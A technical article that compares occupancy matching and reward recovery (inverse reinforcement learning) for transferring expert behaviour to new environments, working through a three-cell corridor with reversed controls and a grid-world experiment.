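# Transferring expert behaviour to new environments by matching occupancy measures or by recovering a reward

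## Expert demonstrations, rewards and occupancy measures

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act by observing an expert, which may be a person or another program. The expert's demonstrations are records of the states it encountered and the actions it took in them. The approach suits tasks that people perform well but cannot specify exactly. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of highway driving. A competent driver balances speed, following distance, distance from pedestrians and the nuisance of changing lanes, but cannot write down how much each counts.

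A learner may have to act in a different environment from the expert's. For example, engineers often collect demonstrations in a simulator and then run the trained system in the real world, where movements may have different effects and some areas may be off limits. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, treat this as a distinct problem. The *source environment* is where the expert acted, and the *target environment* is where the learner must act. The two can differ in what each action does, where the agent starts, or which states it may enter.

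A learner can transfer expert behaviour to a new environment in two broad ways. In *occupancy matching*, it reproduces how the expert divided its time among states and actions. In *reward recovery*, it infers a numerical reward that explains the expert's behaviour, then plans for that reward in the target environment. Both methods reproduce the expert's behaviour in the source environment, but they can lead to different behaviour in a new one.

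### The environment and the task

Both methods rest on the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of step-by-step decisions. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes it in full. At each step the environment is in a *state* s and the agent picks an *action* a. The *dynamics* P(s′|s,a) give the probability that the next state is s′, which depends only on the current state and action. A *policy* π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. A policy is deterministic if it always takes the same action in the same state.

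The *reward* r(s,a) assigns a number to each state-action pair. A reward t steps after the start is weighted by γᵗ, where the *discount factor* γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count less. The *return* of a policy is the expected sum of these weighted rewards.

Some authors let the reward depend on the next state as well. Skalse and Abate point out that averaging such a reward over the possible next states gives a reward that depends only on states and actions, with the same returns. The average uses the dynamics, so the two rewards are interchangeable only while the dynamics stay the same. Substituting one for the other can therefore matter when the reward is transferred to another environment.

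A corridor of three cells, A, B and C, in that order, illustrates these definitions. The actions are left, right and stay, and a move into a wall leaves the agent in place. The true reward is 1 for each step spent in C and 0 elsewhere, and γ = 0.5. The expert starts in A, plays right twice, and then stays in C forever. It reaches C at step 2, so its return is 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625 + … = 0.5. No policy can reach C sooner, so none earns more. An agent that kept playing right in C would earn the same return, because the wall would keep it there.

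Success in the target environment means obtaining as much as possible of the reward that the expert was pursuing. Lazzati and Metelli measure the shortfall by *suboptimality*, which is the return of the best permitted policy in the target environment minus the return of the learner's policy there, both calculated with the expert's true reward. Constraints determine which policies are permitted. Lazzati and Metelli assign a cost to each state and action and allow only policies whose expected discounted cost stays within a set budget. With a budget of zero, the agent cannot enter any cell that has a positive cost.

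Suboptimality compares the learner's return with the best return any permitted policy could achieve in the target environment, not with the expert's return in the source environment. A learner that stayed in A for ever in the original corridor would earn nothing, and its suboptimality would be 0.5. A researcher who built the simulation can calculate this figure, but the learner cannot, because it has no access to the true reward.

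### Occupancy measures

The *occupancy measure* of a policy is the discounted share of time that the policy spends in each state-action pair:

d(s,a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The sum runs over all steps t ≥ 0, and P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) is the probability that the agent is in state s and takes action a at step t. The weights γᵗ add up to 1/(1 − γ), so the factor 1 − γ in front makes the shares add up to 1. Milosevic and Scherf (2025), in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, interpret d(s,a) as the probability that (s,a) is the last pair before the process halts, if it halts after each step with probability 1 − γ. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, leave out the factor 1 − γ, so their occupancies add up to 1/(1 − γ).

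For the expert in the corridor the calculation is short.

| Step | Cell and action | Discounted share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A, right | 0.5 |
| 1 | B, right | 0.25 |
| 2 and all later steps | C, stay | 0.125 + 0.0625 + … = 0.25 |

Half of the expert's occupancy is therefore on A, a cell that it leaves immediately and never returns to. This is because the discount factor gives early steps the most weight, so the occupancy of a state-action pair is a poor guide to how much the expert cared about being there. Summing over actions gives the *state-only* occupancy, which is 0.5 in A, 0.25 in B and 0.25 in C. An agent that played right in C instead of staying would have the same state-only occupancy but a different state-action occupancy.

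Multiplying each pair's occupancy by its reward and adding up the products gives (1 − γ) times the return. In the corridor, only the pair (C, stay) contributes, so the sum is 0.25 × 1 = 0.25, and dividing by 1 − γ gives the return of 0.5. Some papers state suboptimality on the smaller scale. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the difference between two such sums, which is (1 − γ) times the difference in returns. Under this definition, the suboptimality of the agent that never leaves A would be 0.25.

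An arbitrary set of shares will not do as an occupancy measure, because an agent can only be in a state if it started there or moved there from somewhere. The *flow equations* express this condition. For every state s,

Σₐ d(s,a) = (1 − γ) μ(s) + γ Σ P(s|s′,a′) d(s′,a′)

Here μ(s) is the probability of starting in s, and the last sum runs over every state s′ and action a′ that might have led to s. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the equations as conservation of flow, meaning that the discounted rate of entry into each state equals the rate of exit. A set of non-negative numbers satisfies the equations if and only if it is the occupancy measure of some policy.

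The expert in the corridor passes the test. Nothing flows into A after the start, so its share is (1 − γ) × 1 = 0.5. Cell B receives γ times the share of (A, right), which is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Cell C receives flow from B and from itself, which gives 0.5 × (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.25. An agent that starts in A cannot have an occupancy of 1 on (C, stay), because the left side of the flow equation for C would be 1 and the right side only 0.5. C is two steps from A, so no policy can have a share above 0.25 there.

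The flow equations are linear, and the occupancy measures that satisfy them form a convex polytope, a flat-sided region in a space with one dimension for each state-action pair. Each corner is the occupancy measure of a deterministic policy. Return is also linear in the occupancy, so finding the best policy means maximising a linear function over this region, which is a linear program. A constraint on expected cost adds one more linear inequality, and a closed cell has an occupancy of zero.

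Skalse and Abate note that a policy's return can be computed in two steps. The first maps the policy to its occupancy measure without using the reward, and the second weights that occupancy measure by the reward. New dynamics or a new starting state change the flow equations, and therefore the set of occupancy measures that any learner can achieve. The reward only determines which occupancy measure in that set is best.

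It is also possible to go back from an occupancy measure to a policy. Divide the occupancy of each pair by the total occupancy of its state:

π(a|s) = d(s,a) / d(s)

where d(s) is the state-only occupancy. Syed, Bowling and Schapire, in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* (2008), proved the result that Ho and Ermon rely on here, namely that each valid occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy. This needs a qualification. Where d(s) is zero the formula divides zero by zero, and as *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (2026) observes, any action could be used in such a state without altering the occupancy measure. The correspondence is therefore one-to-one only on the *visited states*, those that the expert's policy reaches with positive probability.

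The expert in the corridor visits all three cells, so its occupancy determines its whole policy. If it had started in B, its occupancy would have been 0.5 on (B, right) and 0.5 on (C, stay), with no information about what the expert does in A. But the learner may have to start in A in the target environment.

### Three models of the expert

Working back from behaviour to reward requires an assumption about how the expert's behaviour depends on its reward. Most methods adopt one of three.

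The simplest assumption is that the expert is *optimal*, meaning that its policy has the highest possible return. This constrains the expert's actions only in the states it visits, since actions elsewhere do not affect the return. Ties are allowed, so the corridor expert counts as optimal even though choosing right in C would have given the same return.

A *soft-optimal* expert maximises its reward plus a bonus for randomness. At each step it receives r(s,a) − λ log π(a|s), where λ > 0 sets the size of the bonus. The bonus is larger for actions the expert rarely takes, and on average it equals λ times the policy's entropy, a standard measure of unpredictability. Skalse and Abate defend this as a rough model of limited rationality. They give the example of a traveller who chooses a direct train over a slightly faster route with several changes, because a missed connection would delay the traveller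 by more than the faster route saves. Soft-optimality favours plans that still work when some steps go wrong.

The third model starts from the *optimal action value* Q*(s,a), which is the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on, with no bonus for randomness. In cell B of the corridor it is 1 for right, 0.5 for stay and 0.25 for left. The model applies a *softmax* to these values, so the expert takes each action with probability proportional to exp(Q*(s,a)/β), where a smaller β makes it more consistent. With β = 0.25, the expert in cell B would play right 84% of the time, stay 11% and left 4%. A soft-optimal expert with λ = 0.25 would play right slightly more often, about 88% of the time, because it values C more highly. Right and stay are equally good in C, so it can mix them there without lowering its return and collect the bonus for randomness. The softmax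 expert chooses each action as if it would act optimally afterwards, even though its later actions are also random.

Both models give every action a positive probability. The corridor expert never deviates, so neither model fits it exactly under any finite reward, and the optimal model is the appropriate one for it.

Whichever model applies, the expert's behaviour does not determine the reward. The *feasible set* is the set of all rewards consistent with that behaviour in the source environment. In the corridor, under the optimal model, it contains the true reward and any positive multiple of it. It also contains a reward of 1 for each of the three actions the expert took and 0 for everything else. Even a constant reward belongs to the set, since it makes every policy optimal. Kim and colleagues warn that a solver given only the feasibility conditions may return a constant reward.

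None of the three models matches real human behaviour exactly, and Skalse and Abate found that even a mild error in the assumed discount factor or dynamics can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

### The two procedures and their baseline

The natural baseline is *behavioural cloning*, which involves no planning:

1. For each state in the demonstrations, record how often the expert took each action.
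2. In the target environment, take actions in the same proportions.

Cloning needs a separate rule for states that the demonstrations do not cover. The version that Abbeel and Ng used as a comparison picks an action at random in those states. Ho and Ermon note that cloning tends to need large amounts of data even when the environment stays the same, because errors compound. Small mistakes take the learner into states that the demonstrations do not cover, where it makes further mistakes.

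Occupancy matching looks at the whole course of behaviour:

1. Estimate the expert's occupancy measure from the demonstrations.
2. Write down the flow equations for the dynamics and starting state of the target environment, and add any constraints.
3. Among the occupancy measures that satisfy them, find the one closest to the expert's.
4. Read the policy off that occupancy measure.

Finding the policy whose occupancy measure is closest to the expert's requires a measure of distance. Any sensible distance selects an exact match if one is possible. Otherwise, different distances may select different policies, and the method gives no reason to prefer one. The learner may also take actions that the expert never took in a given state, if this brings its overall occupancy measure closer to the expert's.

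Reward recovery, which the literature calls inverse reinforcement learning when it refers to the inference step, proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a model of the expert.
2. Find the rewards that, under this model, explain the expert's behaviour in the source environment.
3. Select one of them.
4. Compute the best permitted policy for that reward in the target environment.

Step 2 generally depends on the source environment's dynamics, because whether the expert's action was the best available depends on where the other actions would have led. Step 3 needs a selection rule, which the demonstrations do not provide.

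The case for recovering a reward dates from the beginnings of the field, when Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) set out the problem of extracting a reward from optimal behaviour. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes their argument that the reward is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". A policy lists what to do in each state of one environment, whereas a planner can use the same reward in another. But this argument applies to the true reward, which is hard to identify because, as Ng and Russell pointed out, many rewards make the observed policy optimal. They proposed, as a heuristic, choosing the reward that best separates the observed policy from inferior ones.

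Abbeel and Ng took the same view of rewards, but their guarantee does not depend on finding the right one. They assumed that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, such as whether a car has just hit another or is in the middle lane. A policy's *feature expectations* are the expected discounted totals of these features. The policy's return is the same weighted sum of its feature expectations, so two policies with nearly equal feature expectations have nearly equal returns, whatever the weights.

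Abbeel and Ng's algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy. In each round, it finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, computes an optimal policy for those weights and adds it to the collection. When the margin falls to a chosen tolerance ε, some mixture of the collected policies has feature expectations within ε of the expert's. For k features, this takes at most on the order of k/((1 − γ)²ε²) × log(k/((1 − γ)ε)) rounds. The weights in each round are a guess at the reward, and Abbeel and Ng say that the algorithm need not recover the true one. The learner's performance is close to the expert's because their feature expectations nearly match. The proof assumes that the expert and the learner are in the same environment.

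Matching features is a coarser form of matching occupancies. Feature expectations are weighted sums of occupancies, so two policies with the same occupancy agree on every feature, but the converse does not hold. If the only feature in the corridor is being in C, an agent that takes the action "right" against the wall matches the expert. Its state-action occupancy still differs from the expert's for a quarter of the expert's time, although it loses no reward.

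## Why the two methods agree in the original environment and differ in a new one

In the source environment, occupancy matching and reward recovery are two ways of solving the same optimisation problem. Ho and Ermon proved this for a soft-optimal expert, using the source dynamics both to infer the reward and to plan with it. In a new environment, reward recovery still infers the reward using the source dynamics but plans with the new dynamics, so the two methods can produce different policies.

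### Reward inference as the dual of occupancy matching

Ho and Ermon use costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed. The version below uses rewards, sets the size λ of the randomness bonus to 1, and measures occupancy as shares, which changes only the scale.

Let F be the set of occupancy measures that satisfy the flow equations of the source environment, and let d_E be the expert's. The entropy of a policy, written in terms of its occupancy, is

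H(d) = −Σ d(s,a) log [d(s,a)/d(s)]

The matching problem is to maximise H(d) over all d in F, subject to d(s,a) = d_E(s,a) for every state-action pair. Only d_E meets these conditions, so the answer is obvious. The interest lies in solving the problem with Lagrange multipliers, which replace each condition with a price for breaking it:

1. Attach a number r(s,a) to each condition and form L(d,r) = H(d) + Σ r(s,a)[d(s,a) − d_E(s,a)].
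2. Hold r fixed and maximise L over d in F. The part containing d_E is now a constant, so this step is planning with reward r and a bonus for randomness.
3. Choose the r that makes this maximum as small as possible. Under that r, the expert comes closest to being the best policy. This step is reward inference.
4. Plan with the chosen r. The result is d_E.

The last step depends on F being convex and H being strictly concave. Maximising first and minimising second therefore gives the same value as the reverse order. Strict concavity also means that only one occupancy measure maximises L at the chosen r, and it has to be d_E. Ho and Ermon conclude that the inferred reward is the set of multipliers for the matching problem, and that planning with it reproduces the expert's occupancy exactly.

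The bonus for randomness is essential here. Without it, step 3 could return a constant reward, and step 4 any policy at all.

The result also assumes that a minimising reward exists. None exists for the corridor expert, but increasing the rewards for its three actions far enough brings the planned occupancy as close to the expert's as desired.

Ho and Ermon's more general result allows a convex penalty ψ(r) on the reward in step 3. Inferring a reward and planning with it then gives the policy that minimises

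ψ*(d_E − d) − H(d), where ψ*(x) = max over r of [Σ r(s,a)x(s,a) − ψ(r)]

The function ψ* acts as a distance between the two occupancy measures. If ψ is constant, r can be made arbitrarily large, so ψ* is infinite for any mismatch and the learner must match the expert exactly. If the only restriction is that every reward lies between −1 and 1, ψ* is the ℓ1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences. Abbeel and Ng restrict rewards to weighted sums of features whose weight vector has length at most 1, which makes ψ* the Euclidean distance between feature expectations. Choosing a distance for occupancy matching is therefore the same as choosing which rewards to allow. Ho and Ermon warn that a narrow class of rewards may contain none that explains the expert, and then the learner will not reproduce the expert even in the source environment.

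The proof uses the same set F, defined by the source dynamics and starting state, in steps 2 and 4. A learner that transfers a recovered reward uses the source environment's set in steps 1 to 3 but the target's in step 4. Its multipliers are correct for the source set but not guaranteed to be correct for the target set. A learner that matches occupancies in the target environment uses the target's set throughout, so it in effect computes new multipliers.

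### What GAIL's discriminator leaves behind

Exact matching is impractical in a large environment. A limited number of demonstrations leaves most state-action pairs unobserved, and an exact match would forbid the learner to enter any of them. Ho and Ermon therefore proposed generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a learner against a classifier called the *discriminator*. The discriminator's output D(s,a) estimates the probability that a pair came from the learner and not from the expert. The learner receives the reward −log D(s,a), which is higher for pairs that look like the expert's. Together they solve

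min over d, max over D: Σ d(s,a) log D(s,a) + Σ d_E(s,a) log[1 − D(s,a)] − λH(d)

For a fixed learner, each pair can be treated separately. Setting the derivative with respect to D(s,a) to zero gives

D(s,a) = d(s,a) / [d(s,a) + d_E(s,a)]

With this discriminator, the first two terms equal the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the occupancy measures, up to a constant. This divergence is zero only when the two measures are equal. If λ = 0, the best learner has d = d_E, and the discriminator's output is 0.5. The reward is then −log 0.5, or about 0.69, for every pair. Every policy earns the same total, so a planner in a new environment cannot use this reward to choose between policies. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider the discriminator unsuitable as a reward for this reason.

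They describe the discriminator's output as 0.5 for all states and actions, which is slightly too strong. For state-action pairs that neither the expert nor the learner visits, the formula divides zero by zero, so any output is optimal. In the corridor, the objective fixes the output for only three of the nine pairs. The argument also assumes λ = 0. With a positive λ, the learner imitates the expert less accurately in exchange for more randomness, so the discriminator can still partly distinguish them. Ho and Ermon used no randomness bonus (λ = 0) on eight of their nine tasks.

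None of this matters while the environment stays the same, because the learner keeps the policy and can discard the discriminator. On most of the harder simulated control tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance.

Before training ends, the discriminator's output does vary. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) points out that this output is a ratio of occupancies, which depend on the training environment's dynamics, so a reward taken from it carries those dynamics into the new environment. The output also reflects the learner's current mistakes, which change with every update.

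Fu and colleagues changed the form of the discriminator so that it would still contain information about the expert after training. In their basic version, the estimated probability that a pair came from the expert is exp f(s,a) / [exp f(s,a) + π(a|s)], where π is the learner's policy and f is a learned function. The discriminator now outputs 0.5 only when exp f(s,a) = π(a|s). At the optimum, π matches the expert's policy, so f is the logarithm of that policy, which varies from action to action. Whether f is useful in a new environment depends on what it has in common with the expert's true reward.

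### The feasible set and potential shaping

For an optimal expert, Kim and colleagues define a reward as feasible if no occupancy measure in F earns more than d_E:

Σ r(s,a) d_E(s,a) = max over d in F of Σ r(s,a) d(s,a)

These are the rewards that step 3 of the duality would accept if there were no randomness bonus. Lazzati and Metelli state the same condition state by state: in each visited state, the expert's action must have the highest optimal action value. When the expert visits every state, a reward is feasible exactly when it can be written as

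r(s,a) = V(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) − g(s,a)

Here V can be any function of the state, and whichever function is chosen gives the optimal value of each state under r. The loss from taking action a once in state s and acting optimally afterwards is g(s,a). It is zero for the expert's action and zero or more for any other.

In the corridor, the three values of V and six losses can be chosen freely, and these nine numbers determine the nine rewards. The demonstrations therefore constrain the rewards only through inequalities and do not fix any of them. The true reward function has V = 0.5 in A, 1 in B and 2 in C. The reward function that gives 1 for each of the expert's three actions has V = 2 everywhere and a loss of 1 for every other action.

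A soft-optimal expert reveals more, because the frequencies of its actions show how much worse the alternatives are. Within a state,

Q(s,a) − Q(s,a′) = λ log [π_E(a|s) / π_E(a′|s)]

where Q is the action value including later bonuses for randomness. The feasible rewards are then

r(s,a) = λ log π_E(a|s) + V(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)

Only V remains free, so a soft-optimal expert in the corridor would leave three numbers undetermined.

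The freedom to choose V is the freedom to apply *potential shaping*. Fu and colleagues trace this to a 1999 result by Andrew Ng and co-authors. Take any function Φ of the state, called the potential, and replace the reward with

r̂(s,a,s′) = r(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The optimal policy stays the same. Averaging over the next state gives the state-action form:

r̂(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a)Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

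Shaping is harmless in the source environment because of the flow equations. They imply that the added terms, weighted by the occupancies and summed, equal −(1 − γ) Σ μ(s)Φ(s) for every policy. This total depends only on where the agent starts, so shaping changes the return of all policies by the same amount.

In a target environment with dynamics P′, the occupancies obey different flow equations and the terms no longer cancel. Apart from a constant, planning there with the state-action form of r̂ is equivalent to planning with

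r(s,a) + γ Σ [P(s′|s,a) − P′(s′|s,a)] Φ(s′)

The shaped reward depends on the old dynamics P. It gives a bonus to an action that used to lead to a state of high potential and now leads to one of low potential, and it penalises an action that now leads to a state of higher potential than before.

The form that keeps the next state as an argument does not have this defect, because the planner looks up the potential of the state the agent reaches. Fu and colleagues word their warning to include this form, but their example uses the state-action form, and the 1999 theorem holds for the next-state form under any dynamics. A learner cannot easily take advantage of this. In a deterministic source environment, each action in a state always leads to the same next state, so the demonstrations give no way to separate the reward for an action from the reward for its result.

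An extreme case of shaping uses the expert's own value function as the potential. For a soft-optimal expert, this gives r̂(s,a) = λ log π_E(a|s). Rawat and Rust call it a trivial estimator that fits the observed behaviour perfectly. Consider a planner that uses this reward with the same randomness bonus. At each step it receives

λ log π_E(a|s) − λ log π(a|s)

The average of this quantity over the planner's actions is −λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between π and π_E, a measure of difference that is never negative. The planner does best by making the divergence zero, which means copying the expert in every state. This result doesn't depend on the dynamics, so reward recovery with this reward is behavioural cloning in any environment. The same reward remains in the basic discriminator of Fu and colleagues. In some of their experiments, they found that after the environment had changed,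 it simply encouraged the learner to mimic the expert.

### Does a matched policy satisfy the Bellman equation?

*An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain, 2026) makes a further argument against occupancy matching as a way to recover a reward. The argument concerns the *Bellman equation*, in which the value of a state-action pair equals its immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the next pair. The *Bellman error* at a pair is the difference between the two sides.

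Their lemma compares the expert with a learner that follows a policy π, starting both from the same state and action. Let Q^π be the learner's action value. The expert's occupancy-weighted reward minus the learner's equals the average Bellman error of Q^π. This average is weighted by the expert's occupancy, and each error is calculated with the expert choosing the next action. If the two occupancy measures match, the difference in reward is zero, so the average error is also zero. But positive and negative errors could cancel. Kang and colleagues infer that matching need not satisfy the Bellman equation at every state-action pair, and that the reward cannot then be calculated from Q.

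The identity is correct, but the inference does not follow for an exact match. Q^π always satisfies the Bellman equation for the learner's own policy. Replacing the learner's next action with the expert's produces an error of

γ Σ P(s′|s,a) Σ [π_E(a′|s′) − π(a′|s′)] Q^π(s′,a′)

If the state-action occupancies match exactly, the two policies are identical in every visited state. The error is therefore zero at each state-action pair that leads only to visited states, without any cancellation. All nine pairs in the original corridor meet this condition. The lemma does not capture this result because it uses only the equality of two returns under one reward, whereas matched occupancies give equal returns under every reward.

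Kang and colleagues are right that a matched policy does not identify the reward, because it leaves the value function V undetermined. Inferring a reward from the same demonstrations has the same problem. Kang and colleagues avoid it by assuming that the reward of one "anchor" action is known in each state. Given that assumption and the source dynamics, an exactly matched soft-optimal policy would yield the same reward as their method.

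The anchor comes from *dynamic discrete choice*, a field of economics that estimates people's preferences from their choices over time. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, says that this field and reward inference with a randomness bonus use the same probabilistic model under different names. Rawat and Rust call the anchor assumption "far from innocuous". If the assumed reward is wrong, the model can still fit the observed behaviour perfectly but mispredict what happens in a new environment.

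A weaker version of the argument does hold. As Rawat and Rust restate it, matching controls the error only where the expert goes and leaves Q undetermined elsewhere. Other methods that learn from demonstrations also have trouble where the expert doesn't go. Kang and colleagues tested their own estimator on simulated decisions about when to replace a bus engine. With 50 recorded trajectories, it estimated a reward of −1.07 for a state-action pair that occurred 412 times, where the true value was −1. For a pair that never occurred, it estimated −13.7, where the true value was −10.

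The lemma also assumes that the expert and the learner act in the same environment, so it does not cover matching in a target environment with different dynamics.

### The corridor with left and right reversed

Suppose the corridor keeps its three cells but the controls are reversed, so "left" moves the agent towards C and "right" moves it towards A. The starting cell, A, the discount factor and the true reward stay the same. The best policy is left, left, then stay, with a return of 0.5. The policy learned by behavioural cloning chooses right in A, so the agent hits the wall and never leaves A.

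**State-action matching.** The valid occupancy measure closest to the expert's in ℓ1 distance is

| Pair | Expert | Learner | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A, right) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| (A, left) | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| (B, right) | 1/4 | 1/6 | 1/12 |
| (C, stay) | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |

The learner's shares satisfy the new flow equations. Cell A receives 1/2 from the start and half of the shares of (A, right) and (B, right), which gives 1/2 + 1/2 × (1/2 + 1/6) = 5/6. Cell B receives half the share of (A, left), which is 1/6. The corresponding policy plays right in A with probability 3/5 and left with probability 2/5. In B it always plays right, which takes it back to A, so it never reaches C.

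No policy comes closer. The ℓ1 distance between two sets of shares is 2 × (1 − overlap), where the overlap adds up the smaller of the two shares for each pair. The overlap here is 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3. To bound the overlap of any policy, we can use a reward of 1/3 for (A, right), 1 for (B, right), 1 for (C, stay) and 0 for everything else. Under the reversed controls, its optimal values are 2/3 in A, 4/3 in B and 2 in C. An agent starting in A can therefore earn at most 2/3, or 1/3 on the scale of shares. For any share x of (A, right), the smaller of x and 1/2 is at most x/3 + 1/3, so the overlap of any policy is at most 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3.

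The rewards of 1/3, 1 and 1 are the multipliers for the matching problem in the target environment, up to a change of scale. In A they make left and right equally good, so the rewards alone do not determine how a planner should mix them. In B they favour right, worth 1 + 0.5 × 2/3 = 4/3, over left, worth 0.5 × 2 = 1. Matching therefore does produce a reward for the new environment, but that reward credits the expert's button presses wherever they now lead.

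The learner never reaches C partly because of the choice of distance. Minimising the sum of squared differences instead spreads the mismatch over more pairs, and the learner then spends 5/88 (about 6%) of its discounted time in C, but still 84% in A. Its return is 0.11 out of a possible 0.5.

With state-only matching, the action sequence left, left, stay exactly reproduces the expert's share of time in each cell, so the distance is zero. This works because the same movements are possible in the reversed corridor as in the original, under different action names.

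A planner given the true reward doesn't use the expert's button presses, but it also reaches C by pressing left twice. Once there, it can stay or press left against the wall, since both earn a reward of 1 per step.

**Planning with a shaped reward.** Take the optimal values of the original corridor, 0.5, 1 and 2, as the potential. For right in A, the shaped reward is 0 + 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 = 0. For left in A, which used to hit the wall, it is 0 + 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.25. The full set is

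| Cell | Right | Stay | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| B | 0 | −0.5 | −0.75 |
| C | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

In the original corridor, this reward makes the expert optimal, just as the true reward does. With the controls reversed, an agent that plays right in A forever receives 0 at every step, and no policy can do better because no entry of the reward is positive. Going to C contributes −0.25 at the first step and −0.75 × 0.5 at the second, for a total return of −0.625. The planner therefore stays in A, and its return under the true reward is 0.

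If the same shaped reward keeps the next state as an argument, the reward for each action changes when the controls change. Going left in A now leads to B and earns 0 + 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 = 0, while going right earns −0.25. With these rewards, the planner goes to C.

The table below gives the return of each method under two possible true rewards. The first is the reward of 1 per step in C. The second is 1 for each step that uses one of the expert's three state-action pairs, so that the expert cares about the actions themselves. Both rewards make the expert optimal in the original corridor. After the reversal, the best return is 0.5 under the first reward and 2 under the second.

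| Method | Behaviour from A | Return if being in C matters | Return if the expert's actions matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | right for ever | 0 | 2 |
| State-action matching, ℓ1 | moves between A and B | 0 | 1.33 |
| State-action matching, squared | mostly in A, 6% in C | 0.11 | 1.34 |
| State-only matching | left, left, stay | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Planning, reward for being in C | left, left, stay | 0.5 | 0.5 |
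| Planning, shaped reward on state and action | right for ever | 0 | 2 |
| Planning, shaped reward with next state | left, left, stay | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Planning, reward for the expert's actions | right for ever | 0 | 2 |

The first column of returns splits into two groups, and both occupancy matching and reward recovery appear in each. The result depends more on whether the target includes actions than on which method is used. Whether the target is an occupancy measure or a reward, the learner keeps pressing right if the target includes the expert's actions and goes to C if it includes only states. Fu and colleagues prove a related result for state-only rewards, under conditions on the dynamics.

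*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports tests on sets of ten dynamics, chosen to control how well a reward learned under one transfers to the others. Where rewards transferred perfectly, imitation methods remained competitive with reward learning. As the dynamics became more diverse, standard reward inference, GAIL and behavioural cloning all increasingly stalled when they learned from a single fixed dynamics.

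The second column of returns shows the disadvantage of leaving actions out. If the expert's actions were what mattered, state-only matching would get a return of 0.5 out of 2, and behavioural cloning would be optimal. Demonstrations from the original corridor are the same in either case, so choosing between the two kinds of target requires knowledge of the task.

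## A grid world with reversed controls

Lazzati and Metelli compared the two methods by simulating a larger version of the reversed corridor. They posted the work in September 2025 and published it in May 2026 at AISTATS, a conference on artificial intelligence and statistics. The environment is a 10 × 10 grid, and the agent can go left, right, up or down, or stay in place. In the source environment, each directional action moves the agent one cell in the direction it names. In the target environment, each directional action moves the agent one cell the opposite way, and "stay" works as before. No move is random in either environment.

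The learner has the expert's exact policy for every visited state, as if from unlimited demonstrations, so there is no sampling error. Lazzati and Metelli used two experts. The first follows a fixed route, moving right for a few steps and then stopping. Its discount factor in the source environment is 0.7, and the learner's in the target environment is 0.7 in one run and 0.95 in another. The second expert chooses its actions partly at random. Its source discount factor is 0.9, and the learner's target discount factor is 0.7 or 0.99.

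### Occupancy matching as a linear program

The matching learner looks for the occupancy measure d in the target environment with the smallest ℓ1 distance from the expert's. Write P′ for the target dynamics, γ′ for the target discount factor and μ′(s) for the starting distribution, which is 1 in the starting cell and 0 elsewhere. The problem is to minimise

Σ |d(s,a) − d_E(s,a)|

subject to these conditions:

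- Σₐ d(s,a) = (1 − γ′) μ′(s) + γ′ Σ P′(s|s′,a′) d(s′,a′) for every state s
- Σ c(s,a) d(s,a) ≤ k
- d(s,a) ≥ 0 for every state-action pair, and Σ d(s,a) = 1

The first condition is the set of flow equations for the target environment. The second keeps the expected cost within a budget k, measured on the same scale as the shares, and has no effect in runs without constraints. The requirement that the shares add up to 1 is redundant, because adding the flow equations over all states implies it.

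Absolute values are not linear, so the standard method is to replace each one with an extra variable u(s,a) that must be at least d(s,a) − d_E(s,a) and at least d_E(s,a) − d(s,a). The program then minimises the sum of the u(s,a), and at the minimum each u(s,a) equals the absolute difference. The grid has 500 state-action pairs, so the program has 1,000 variables, with 100 flow equations. Lazzati and Metelli report that each of their experiments took a few seconds on a laptop.

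The expert's occupancy shares depend on the source environment's discount factor, while the flow equations use the target's. At a discount factor of 0.7, the expert's first step accounts for 30% of its occupancy, whereas at 0.95 the learner's first step accounts for 5%. A learner with a different discount factor therefore could not match this expert's occupancy by repeating its route, even if the controls had stayed the same.

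### Choosing among feasible rewards

Lazzati and Metelli sort the existing rules for selecting a reward from the feasible set by the case in which they work well.

A *best-case* method picks any feasible reward and plans with it. The plan is right if that reward is the true one, but otherwise the loss has no bound.

A *worst-case* method finds, for each policy, the feasible reward under which that policy is most suboptimal, then chooses the policy whose greatest suboptimality is smallest. The rewards must be bounded for this to work. Any positive multiple of a feasible reward is also feasible, so without a bound, a policy that is even slightly suboptimal under one feasible reward has unlimited worst-case suboptimality. Lazzati and Metelli give an example in which this happens to every policy, so the method gives no way to choose between them. The usual remedy is to keep every entry of the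 reward between −1 and 1. Lazzati and Metelli object that the effect of this particular bound is unclear, and that the resulting policy may be too cautious and is generally hard to compute.

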